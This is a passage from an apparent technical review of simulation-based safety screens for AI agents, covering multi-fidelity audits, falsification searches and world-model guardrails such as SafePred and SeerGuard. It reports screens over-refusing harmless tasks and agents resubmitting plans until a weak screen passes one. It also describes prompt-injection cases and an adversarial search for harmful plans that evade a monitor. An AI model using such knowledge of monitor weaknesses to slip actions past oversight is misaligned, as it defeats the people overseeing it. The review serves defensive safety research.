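$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[W_i + \alpha\,(Z_i - \mu_Z)\bigr].$$

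Suppose 20 plans run on an isolated copy take the database offline for 4.0 minutes on average. The model predicts an average of 3.0 minutes for these 20 plans and 3.5 minutes for the full set of 2,000. The 20 plans were probably milder than usual, so the estimate should go up. With $\alpha = -1$, it becomes 4.5 minutes.

The best value of $\alpha$ is $-\rho\,\sigma_W/\sigma_Z$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $W$ and $Z$, and $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_Z$ are their standard deviations. The variance of the estimate is then $1-\rho^2$ times that of a plain average of the high-fidelity runs. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 19%, about what a plain average would achieve with five times as many high-fidelity runs. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 75%.

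The direction of the model's errors doesn't matter. If the model understates every outage by two minutes, $Z_i$ and $\mu_Z$ are both two minutes too low and the error cancels. Even a model whose predictions tend to fall as the true values rise can help, because $\rho^2$ is the same for a correlation of −0.9 as for one of 0.9. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated robots in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*. They gave the low-fidelity simulator the reverse of the real reward and found that their method could still be effective. When the low-fidelity data were misleading about how the robot moves, the method also performed better than the alternatives they tested, some of which failed badly. Their method uses the low-fidelity runs only to reduce the estimate's variance, while its expected value is determined by the high-fidelity runs.

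A screen's verdicts can serve as the low-compute predictions. In the audit above, the correlation between a plan being rejected and being harmful is about 0.80. If testers estimated the overall share of harmful plans from a random sample of all 1,000, using the verdicts would cut the variance of that estimate by about 64%.

A screen's pass/fail verdicts can't be used to estimate the most worrying number, the harm rate among passed plans, because those plans all have the same verdict and so there is nothing to correlate with harm. A model that predicts minutes of downtime is more useful, because its predictions still vary among the plans that pass. But if only 1% of plans are harmful, 20 runs of the fuller simulation have an 82% chance of including no harmful plan, and then testers can't estimate the correlation. The estimated harm rate is also an average, so it can't show that any particular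 plan is safe.

### When a cheap simulator can rule out an option

Ruling out particular options requires a stronger condition than correlation. Cutler and colleagues state one for an agent that learns in a series of simulators, from the cheapest up to the real world. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. For every situation and action, they require that

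$$Q^*_{\text{detailed}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{cheap}}(s,a) \le \beta.$$

The simplified simulator is allowed to overvalue an action by any amount but to undervalue it by at most $\beta$. A simulator that breaks this condition for even one action counts as having no fidelity. If harm is negative reward, the condition is close to the optimistic bound with slack $\beta$, but $Q^*$ assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action, whereas a screen assesses a fixed plan.

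The condition lets the agent skip an action in the fuller simulator if the action's value in the simpler one, plus $\beta$, is below what the agent can get another way. In a chain of simulators, the $\beta$ allowances add up, so the simplest one can rule out fewer actions with each extra level.

In the car experiment, the simulator that needed the least compute assumed that the car followed its chosen path exactly. The agent could drop any path that was slow even under this assumption, because it would also be slow on the track. The agent used the simulator with tyre physics to rule out speeds that were too high for the curves, and needed to test only the remaining options on the real car.

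The agent had to choose one turning radius and two speeds from 125 possible combinations. Testing each combination twice on the real car would have taken 250 runs, but with the simulators the agent needed fewer than 60. When the real car's results differed from a simulator's, the method also sent the agent back to a simpler simulator with corrected information. It used fewer than half as many real runs as a method that only moved from simpler simulators toward the real car. In a harder version of the task, where the car chose a new radius and speed for each segment of the track, it used 35% fewer real runs. Each of these results is an average of only three learning runs.

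Cutler and colleagues assume the condition and argue that it is fairly common, because simple simulators tend to model actions as working perfectly. That is plausible for lap times, but on a server, modeling every action as working means dropping preconditions, which can overstate harm. A designer who wants to rely on the condition should therefore look for exceptions. If the model overstated downtime by two minutes in one of the 40 trials of rejected plans, the slack is at least two minutes, and it may be more because 40 trials rarely include the worst case.

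### Searching for failures

Random tests seldom reveal rare harm, so engineers also search for it deliberately. In this method, called falsification, a program looks for conditions under which a system breaks its safety rule. In a multi-fidelity search, the program does much of this in simulators that need less computation, then confirms the failures it finds in a detailed one.

Shahrooei and colleagues tested trained controllers on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and driving on a highway, at a merge and in a roundabout. Each task had a safety rule. The pole, for example, had to stay within nine degrees of vertical, and the cart had to stay within limits on its position and momentum. The search program varied the starting conditions, such as the speeds of nearby cars.

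A statistical model used the runs so far to estimate, for all the simulators together, how close each set of starting conditions would come to breaking the rule. It treated the detailed simulator's result as a multiple of the simpler one's plus a difference that it also estimated. At each step, the program chose the conditions and simulator expected to give the most information per unit of computation. One version of the search used two simulators and another used three. The researchers ran 750 tests of 200 steps each and compared the results with the same kind of search in the detailed simulator alone.

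| Task | Cost of a detailed run (cheap run = 1) | Runs in the detailed simulator, two-simulator search (%) | Saving in cost per real failure, both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 20.8 | 23.3 | 32–50 |
| Spacecraft landing | 4.5 | 27.2 | 65–69 |
| Highway | 14.5 | 10.6 | 18–26 |
| Merge | 2.6 | 8.3 | 3–58 |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 12.6 | 61–70 |

The wide range for the merge probably arises because the three-simulator search ran half of its tests in the detailed simulator.

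A failure found in a less detailed simulator counted as a false alarm if it did not recur in the detailed one. Mixing simulators reduced false alarms compared with searching only in the less detailed ones. The share of reported failures that were real was about 26% higher for the pole task, 30% higher for the spacecraft task and 12% higher for the highway task, with larger gains for the other two tasks.

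The savings are in cost, not in the number of runs. For the same number of steps, a search in the detailed simulator alone found more real failures on four of the five tasks. The cost figures in the table aren't pure computing time, because the researchers multiplied the ratio of running times by a measure of how similar the two simulators' outputs were. In the earlier *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022) assumed that a detailed run cost five times as much as a simplified one, and their search needed 10% to 24% fewer detailed runs.

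### Turning a cheap failure into a real one

A crash in a cheap simulator may not recur exactly in a detailed one even when a very similar crash is possible there. Koren and colleagues therefore use the cheap crash as a starting point for a second search. Their program controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and looks for the likeliest collision:

1. It finds a collision in the cheap simulator.
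2. It starts the detailed simulator a few moments before that collision and trains a neural network to cause one from there.
3. When the network succeeds, the program moves the starting point further back and trains again, until the network can cause a collision from the beginning.
4. If the program moves back five times in a row without a collision, it discards the candidate as a false alarm.

In four tests, this method took between 4.7% and 44.1% as many steps in the detailed simulator as a direct search did. In the test where the faster simulator differed only in using longer time steps, however, the method took 45,360 steps across both simulators when it trained a new network, compared with 44,800 for the direct search. It saved computation only because most of those steps ran in the faster simulator. The researchers also found a collision in NVIDIA's industrial simulator DriveSim with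 4,060 detailed steps. That took ten hours, or about nine seconds a step, so an unguided search in such a simulator would be very slow.

The fourth step can discard a real failure. The researchers sometimes started the search with the network they had already trained in the simplified simulator. This was usually faster, but in several cases it found no collision when a fresh network did. A search that finds no collision therefore doesn't show that the candidate was a false alarm.

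*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) gives a small example of how an omission causes false alarms. An adversary tries to intercept another agent on a four-by-four grid. The simplified simulator leaves out the puddles, where a move succeeds only 20% of the time. An interception that depends on crossing a puddle in time works in the simplified simulator but usually doesn't work in the detailed one, so the program rechecks every candidate in the detailed simulator. Early in the search, it found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the detailed simulator alone, but this advantage disappeared once both searches had learned the grid.

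Their program also uses an allowance like Cutler's $\beta$, but sets it to 1,250 in a game where an interception earns 50 points. An allowance that large can exclude almost nothing, so the recheck has to catch the errors.

A search that starts from failures found in a simplified simulator can miss failures that have no close counterpart there. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that an estimate of the total probability of failure based on such a search might be much too low. They accept this limitation because they only want to find likely and instructive failures.

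For a screen, the limitation is much more serious. The screen already rejects the plans that fail in its cheap model, so a search that starts from those failures is badly suited to finding false passes. An auditor should look for disagreement instead, by solving

$$\max_{p}\; L_R(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_M(p) \le t,$$

where $L_R(p)$ is the harm that plan $p$ does in the reference. This asks for the most harmful plan that the screen would pass. The gap that Shahrooei and colleagues' statistical model learns could guide the search towards plans on which the two simulators differ most. The auditor would be doing what a determined agent does when it searches for passing plans, but on a copy of the server, and would report the results to the designer.

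### When does a screen save money?

Suppose every plan that passes the screen still gets the full check. Let $c$ be the cost of screening a plan, $C$ the cost of the full check, and $r$ the share of plans that the screen rejects. Without the screen, each plan costs $C$. With it, each plan costs $c + (1-r)C$ on average. The screen saves money only if

$$c + (1-r)\,C < C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{c}{C}.$$

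A screen saves compute only if the share of plans it rejects exceeds the compute it uses per plan divided by the compute a full check uses. The screen in the audit rejects 10% of plans, so it must use less than a tenth of the compute of a full check. If it uses a fiftieth, total compute falls by 8%. The saving can never exceed the share rejected, so a screen that rejects 1% of plans saves at most 1%.

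Auditing the screen uses up some of the compute it saves. If testers run a share $a$ of the rejected plans through the full check, the condition becomes $r(1-a) > c/C$. With $r = 0.1$ and 40 of every 100 rejections audited, the screen must use less than 6% of the compute of a full check. Testers could audit a large share at first and reduce it later, but they would then be slower to notice if the agent's plans changed.

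The rule also treats a rejected plan as the end of the matter, whereas an agent usually revises the plan and tries again. Suppose that it keeps submitting new plans until one gets through, that the new plans are like the old ones, and that the full check is always right. Let $f$ be the share of harmless plans that the screen rejects. Each task then needs more attempts, by a factor of $1/(1-f)$, and the screen saves money only if

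$$r - f > \frac{c}{C}.$$

In the audit, $r - f$ is 10% − 2.7% = 7.3%. Rejecting harmless plans wastes money because the agent has to replace them, and the replacements also need checking.

If there is no time for a full check on every pass, whether to run one can be decided by weighing its cost against the damage it would prevent. In the audit, 1% of passes are harmful, so a full check is worth paying for whenever the harm would cost more than 100 times as much as the check. Losing the last backup of a company's database would nearly always cost more than that.

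When several references require different amounts of resources, testers also have to decide which to use next. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) gives a rule for this, though for training an agent rather than auditing one. The program picks the simulator with the highest expected information per unit of resources used. If that highest value is below a threshold, it uses the most detailed simulator. On a simulated running robot, this gave better results with the same total resources than always using either the least resource-intensive simulator or the most detailed one.

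### Language models as simulators

Many of the tools that agents use have no detailed simulator, and building an isolated copy of each takes a lot of work. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) had a language model make up the tools' responses instead. Their system, ToolEmu, covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found could really happen.

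The reviewers judged 68.8% of the reported failures to be real and nearly a third to be false alarms. Their judgment is a weaker reference than a real run, since they may also not know how a tool would respond. The 68.8% also covers only reported failures, so it doesn't measure how many real failures the emulator missed because its simulated responses were too favorable. It corresponds to the audit's 30 harmful plans out of 40, without the nine harmful plans that passed. ToolEmu relied on a language model from 2023, so the figure is mostly of historical interest.

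*From Word to World* (2025) examines when a language model's predictions match a text environment closely enough to be useful. Across five environments, the predictions of models with enough training stayed consistent about the situation as an agent acted, and the models improved steadily with more data and larger size. Agents also did better when they used the models to check actions before taking them. But the benefit depended heavily on the environment's complexity and on whether the training data covered the agents' kinds of behaviour.

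Coverage is the harder condition for a safety screen to meet. Logs from well-run servers contain hardly any deletions of a last backup, and a test drawn from the same logs won't reveal the gap. Testers can find it only by deliberately adding such plans to the test and running them on an isolated copy of the server. They should report those results separately from the random sample, because a test set with many added disasters can't be used to estimate how often the screen fails in ordinary use.

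## Do predictive screens make present-day agents safer?

In most tests so far, language-model agents broke fewer safety rules when a predictive screen had to approve each action. The screens also blocked harmless work, and it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the predictions. Most of these screens use a language model to make the predictions, so nobody has proved whether their errors tend to overstate or understate danger. The screens usually judge one proposed action at a time, not a finished plan.

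### SafePred: screening an agent that operates a computer

SafePred, the screen that Chen and colleagues built for computer-use agents, uses a language model to predict the immediate and long-term effects of a proposed action. The long-term prediction covers how the action would affect the rest of the task, for example by permanently deleting something or blocking a later step. If the predicted risk is too high, SafePred has the agent revise its plan. Before the task starts, a language model extracts the rules from safety documents, merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal.

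Chen and colleagues use a general description of an action's long-term effects because they consider step-by-step simulation unreliable when an attacker can change a web page at any moment. In one test, the agent was about to enter a made-up password for a command that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts. After this feedback, the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the password.

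The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. Chen and colleagues took 100 desktop tasks from a larger test set, OS-Harm. Some contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a file or web page, and in others the agent may cause harm by its own mistake. The researchers also used WASP, which has 84 website tasks, all with prompt injections. They compared SafePred with a general safety prompt and with HarmonyGuard, a screen that checks the agent's output against the rules without predicting consequences.

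| Screen | OS-Harm: followed the rules (%) | OS-Harm: completed (%) | WASP: followed the rules (%) | WASP: completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred had the best score in every column. The number of completed WASP tasks rose, probably because an agent that ignores an attacker's instructions is more likely to finish the user's task.

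The evidence is weaker for delayed harm, which is the reason to use prediction at all. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, and without a screen the agent broke a rule in only three of them. SafePred prevented all three violations. The general safety prompt did too, but with it the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35.0%, the same figure it gives for all 100 tasks. Its other figures imply 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a screen. When the researchers removed the long-term prediction, there were again three violations. This supports the design, but three tasks are very few, and Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

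Chen and colleagues also took the screen's rules from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so the rules fitted the harms in the tests, an advantage an administrator wouldn't have. They report that SafePred fails when the rules are vague, even if it predicts the future state correctly.

In a separate test, several screens labelled each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6% of steps correctly, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and the safety classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 89.4%. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps, while the classifier wrongly flagged 2.5%. Prediction added little here, perhaps because prompt injections are often visible before the agent acts.

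SafePred nearly doubled the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) used per task, and tasks took three times as long. A smaller version, which Chen and colleagues trained on 1,417 examples of larger models' predictions, scored 94% for following the rules on OS-Harm, one point below the general safety prompt. The agent completed 23% of tasks with the smaller version, compared with 16% with the prompt. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the smaller version may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

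### SeerGuard: screening an agent that operates a phone

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, screen agents that tap, swipe and type on a phone:

1. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's instruction and refuses it if it is plainly malicious.
2. At each step, the same model receives a screenshot and the proposed action. It describes in words what the phone would show next, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason.
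3. If the label is "unsafe", the run ends. The agent doesn't get a chance to revise the action.

The model describes the next screen instead of drawing it, because an image would take far more computation and most of its detail is irrelevant to safety. Recordings of dangerous phone use are scarce, so Yu and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of 148,000 examples, including general safety judgements, recorded phone use with safety labels, and invented descriptions of risky actions in 100 popular apps.

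They tested the screen on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Their published scores are weighted sums that combine success on one group with success on the other. Solving for the underlying rates gives approximately these figures:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed: alone → with SeerGuard (%) | Low-risk tasks completed: alone → with SeerGuard (%) | Low-risk tasks refused: alone → with SeerGuard (%) |
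|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37 → 13 | 92 → 65 | 1 → 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 → 16 | 93 → 69 | 0 → 26 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43 → 13 | 42 → 34 | 0 → 17 |

SeerGuard cut the completion of high-risk tasks by about two-thirds for every agent, but it also lowered GPT-5.1's and Gemini's completion of harmless tasks by about 25 percentage points. The weighted scores obscure this loss. GPT-5.1's combined score rises from 0.573 to 0.679 when high-risk tasks get most of the weight, but falls from 0.703 to 0.668 when the weights are equal.

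Nearly all the protection came from checking actions. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent, screening only the instruction lowered completion of high-risk tasks from 43% to about 38%, while screening only the actions lowered it to about 13%. This is expected, because 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks have harmless instructions, such as a request to check the latest post in an app. In one case, a post told the agent to buy 100 Nvidia shares. SeerGuard stopped the agent from opening the trading app, while the same base model without the special training allowed it.

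That training mainly reduced false rejections. When Yu and colleagues used the untrained base model as the screen, the agent completed about 14% of high-risk tasks, almost the same as with SeerGuard. But it refused about 29% of low-risk tasks, compared with 17% with SeerGuard.

Another test used 204 recorded phone sessions, half of them unsafe. SeerGuard's model flagged 81 of the 102 unsafe sessions but also 41 of the 102 safe ones, even though it could read each entire session. Most sessions in real use are safe, so the false alarms matter more. If only one session in twenty were unsafe, more than 90% of the warnings would be false.

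Each action check took about 1.7 seconds and 3,400 tokens. The average task time still fell from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, because refused tasks end early.

### Other designs, and an alternative to refusing

Three further systems use the prediction in different ways. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to summarise where a run is heading and then judge whether the run is safe. Training rewards a summary both for matching the rest of the run and for leading to a correct judgement.

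*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the screen on the server that supplies the agent's tools. The screen predicts the situation each tool call would lead to and blocks the call if that situation is unsafe. It also hides any tools that could cause harm in that situation, such as one that turns off a firewall. The world model in *DreamGuard* (2026) keeps a compact summary of the run and uses it to estimate the immediate hazard of the next action and the risk in the run so far.

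A screen that only blocks actions can cause harm. If the server's agent has stopped the database to move its files and a screen then blocks every further command, the database stays offline past the five-minute limit. A driving agent that refuses to choose an action at high speed can cause harm in a similar way.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. Their guardrail monitors each action the agent proposes and replaces risky ones with safe ones. They train it by reinforcement learning on the AI model's internal representation of the world, and the same guardrail can work with different agents. In simulated driving and online commerce, they report that it kept agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance. Because the guardrail learns its corrections in training,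 it lacks the guarantee of a shield, which can also replace blocked actions but is built by checking every case that an explicit model allows.

### Optional advice and required checks

The developers of these screens mostly measured whether agents with the screen did better than agents without it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to find out which part of the process helps. They compared three arrangements:

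- **No predictions:** the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Optional advice:** the agent can ask a world model about an action, and can ignore the answer.
- **Required checks:** the world model assesses each eligible action, and a gate blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

Each prediction follows SafePred's format, giving an immediate consequence and a summary of later risks. Four language models served as agents, and each also made its own predictions. HarnessAudit, one of the test sets, covers office-type tasks with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, and its completion score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

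| Agent | Safety: no predictions | Safety: optional advice | Safety: required checks | Completion: no predictions | Completion: optional advice | Completion: required checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
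| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Required checks raised the safety score of all four agents. They also lowered completion for GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra, but reduced it little or not at all for Qwen and Gemini.

The smaller differences could be chance. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen with its own predictions and with those of two other models, and each comparison had a separate baseline without predictions. Qwen's safety scores in the three baselines were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so a difference of two points is weak evidence of an effect. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is barely larger than that. Qwen's own predictions raised its score by 8.3 points, but the other two models' predictions raised it by only 2.7 and 3.7.

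Optional advice made Qwen less safe with all three predictors, by 3.4 to 5.9 points. The four agents each asked for advice at least once in 25% to 47% of their runs on the office tasks. They changed their proposed action after about nine in ten of these consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%, and it was zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

Recorded reasoning suggests one explanation. An agent about to file a compliance report asked for a prediction, received a risk score of zero, and filed the report unchanged. The evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. The agent had treated the pass as confirmation that filing was safe, although a pass from an unproven screen is weak evidence of safety.

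### The household tasks

In the second set of tests, IS-Bench, agents do simulated household tasks. The main safety measure, confirmed safe success, is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and passes the benchmark's safety checks.

| Agent | Safe success: no predictions (%) | Safe success: optional advice (%) | Safe success: required checks (%) | Any success: no predictions (%) | Any success: required checks (%) |
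|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98 | 24.22 | 22.36 | 77.64 | 77.64 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38 | 20.00 | 32.98 | 96.18 | 92.55 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29 | 28.86 | 21.15 | 98.68 | 94.23 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50 | 22.00 | 26.00 | 97.50 | 94.00 |

Only Gemini's safe success rate improved clearly with required checks, and even that gain is uncertain. Its percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 runs without predictions and 31 in 94 runs with required checks. If those counts are right, the two rates cover different sets of runs, and some of the improvement may come from which runs the researchers could score. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success rate fell slightly across all scored runs, but rose from 29.4% to 31.6% when Zhao and colleagues excluded runs in which they couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded safely.

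In one run with required checks, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model's output suggested switching off the strip. The simulated strip had no switch, so this failed, and the agent proposed pouring again. The hazard hadn't changed, but the world model now rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage it. The agent poured, and the run failed both the safety check and the task. When a screen reassesses nearly the same action after each rejection, the agent gets another chance at a false pass.

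Required checks also increased token use. The average office task used about 850,000 tokens, 6.3 times as many as without predictions, and the average household task used about 141,000, 3.2 times as many. By the earlier cost rule, a screen like this saves money only if it replaces a much more expensive check. Otherwise, the administrator has to decide whether the reduction in harm is worth the extra tokens.

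### How high accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recorded runs with known outcomes. Seven models predicted whether an action would be risky and which rules it would break. They predicted up to six actions ahead on the office tasks, counting the proposed action as the first, and up to three on the household tasks.

Some models were fairly accurate but missed many of the risky actions. This is possible because most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags two of those 10 and nothing else, it is right about 92 actions but misses eight risky ones. A model that never flagged anything would still be 90% accurate. Recall, the share of risky actions that a model flags, is a more useful measure for a screen. It is 20% for the model that flags two.

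Recall was especially weak on household tasks when the models didn't have the full rules. Like robot models with an optimism bias, the models often failed to warn of bad outcomes. They could also give the wrong reason for a warning, which matters because the agent uses the reason to revise its action. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted how often the model named at least one rule the agent actually broke.

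For several models, recall and the ability to identify broken rules fell sharply after the first action, even where overall accuracy stayed steady. But some scores recovered at later steps, and Qwen-AgentWorld's recall on the office tasks stayed fairly stable when it predicted each later step directly. Simulating the intermediate steps one by one didn't consistently help.

Part of this decline comes from the test. The models were given only the next action, so to predict a violation at the fourth step they also had to predict the agent's second, third and fourth actions. A screen that receives a complete plan doesn't have to predict the later actions, as long as the agent follows the plan. It still has to predict their consequences, and may be no better at that than the models tested.

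### Altered predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions in five ways on the office tasks to test whether their content mattered. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, damaged its key words, replaced it with filler of about the same length, or reversed the whole prediction so that "safe" became "risky". In a sixth version, they ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and gave the agent the result.

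Unrelated text raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take such results as a sign that the safety gain doesn't depend on faithful use of the prediction. But in this version, and in every other except the reversal, they kept the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky. The gate could therefore still block actions based on a real prediction, even though the explanation was useless. Qwen didn't need a meaningful explanation to score well on safety, but it seems to have needed one to find another way to finish the task. For Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores.

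Reversing the prediction does affect the gate:

| Source of the check | Qwen3.5-27B: safety / completion | GLM-5.3-Flash: safety / completion | Gemini-3.7-Flash: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Real predictions | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Runs in an isolated copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

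When the world model's predictions were reversed, every agent had its best safety score but completed almost nothing. This is probably because the world model rates most actions as safe, so reversing its predictions blocks most of what the agent proposes, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. A safety score is therefore of little use without the agent's completion score.

Running each action in an isolated copy gives better evidence than a prediction, but it made Qwen and GLM no safer than ordinary predictions did. Agents still broke rules later in the run. A trial of one action shows only its immediate result and the harms that the available checks cover. On the server, moving the old backups to the temporary directory would look harmless in a trial because the nightly job that deletes them wouldn't have run yet.

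Gemini is an important exception. Its safety score rose by ten points when results from the isolated copy replaced its own predictions, and its completion score rose slightly. For Gemini, poor predictions do seem to have been a large part of the problem.

### Agents that ignore or misread a good simulator

A perfect prediction is useless if the agent doesn't ask for it or misreads it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, tested this with nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The world model was an exact copy of the environment in four kinds of task, including grid puzzles, navigation and handling objects with a robot arm, so wrong predictions can't explain the results on those tasks. The study measured task success but not safety.

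Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models by four to eight percentage points. It raised the rate of two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, by one or two points. The models used it in anywhere from 7% of cases (one Qwen model) to over 99% (Llama-4-Maverick, whose success rate fell the most). On a separate set of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator, five of the nine models used it in less than 1% of cases.

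Qian and colleagues found that agents often simulated only the action they already favoured, to confirm it, and suggest that agents compare several possible actions instead. Other agents kept simulating and revising without making progress. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, although hard tasks may have caused both the extra simulations and the failures. Forcing agents to simulate every action before executing it lowered success further.

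Zhao and colleagues tested newer models than these, but those agents also seldom asked for predictions on household tasks. Gemini-3.7-Flash asked in 16% of runs, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did. If predictions are optional, a designer can't assume that the agent will ask for one before a dangerous step.

### Why the developers' results look better

Some of the difference comes from the tests. Chen and colleagues used an older agent that broke the rules in 45% of WASP tasks, which left a lot of room for improvement. Many of their tasks also contain an attacker's instruction, which a screen can often recognise in the text. Zhao and colleagues' office tasks include subtler violations, such as reading a record from a neighbouring case. The scoring also differs, and a score that falls from 100 with each violation can't be compared directly with the share of tasks in which an agent follows every rule.

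Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose models with instructions in SafePred's style. They didn't test SeerGuard or JANUS, whose developers trained models specifically for screening. Their results therefore raise concerns about predictors that weren't trained for screening and give reason to run similar checks on those that were.

Xiong and colleagues ran one such check on their own system by removing its predictions. They also gave it a summary of what actually happened next, information no screen could have in real use. The table shows the share of attacks or risky tasks that ended in harm.

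| Version of the screen | AgentDojo (%) | AgentLAB (%) | LPS-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 16.6 | 28.8 | 84.2 |
| Trained judge without predictions | 9.2 | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| Full screen | 5.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Full screen with the true future | 4.1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |

When the researchers removed the predictions, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the reduction in harm remained, so most of it came from having a trained judge that could stop the agent. The predictions reduced harm further and also helped the agent finish harmless work. It completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with predictions and 52.6% without. Replacing the predictions with the true outcomes added only one to three percentage points of protection, which suggests that better forecasts alone wouldn't improve this particular screen much.

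Differences in training may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that agents use predictions poorly. Xiong and colleagues rewarded their model for writing summaries that led to correct judgements, whereas the agents in the other two studies had no such training. When Xiong and colleagues trained the predictions and judgements separately, harm on LPS-Bench rose from 7.5% to 48.4%. These are the developers' own figures, and the training took place in environments simulated by a language model, so an independent test would be valuable.

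The most useful comparison is between a screen that predicts and one that doesn't but uses as much computation. Chen and colleagues came close to this by comparing SafePred, which predicts, with HarmonyGuard, which doesn't. Both used the same language model and took about the same time per task. The agent broke a rule in seven of the 100 OS-Harm tasks with HarmonyGuard and in one with SafePred. But SafePred used 56% more tokens and also had the agent revise its overall plan, so prediction alone may not explain the difference.
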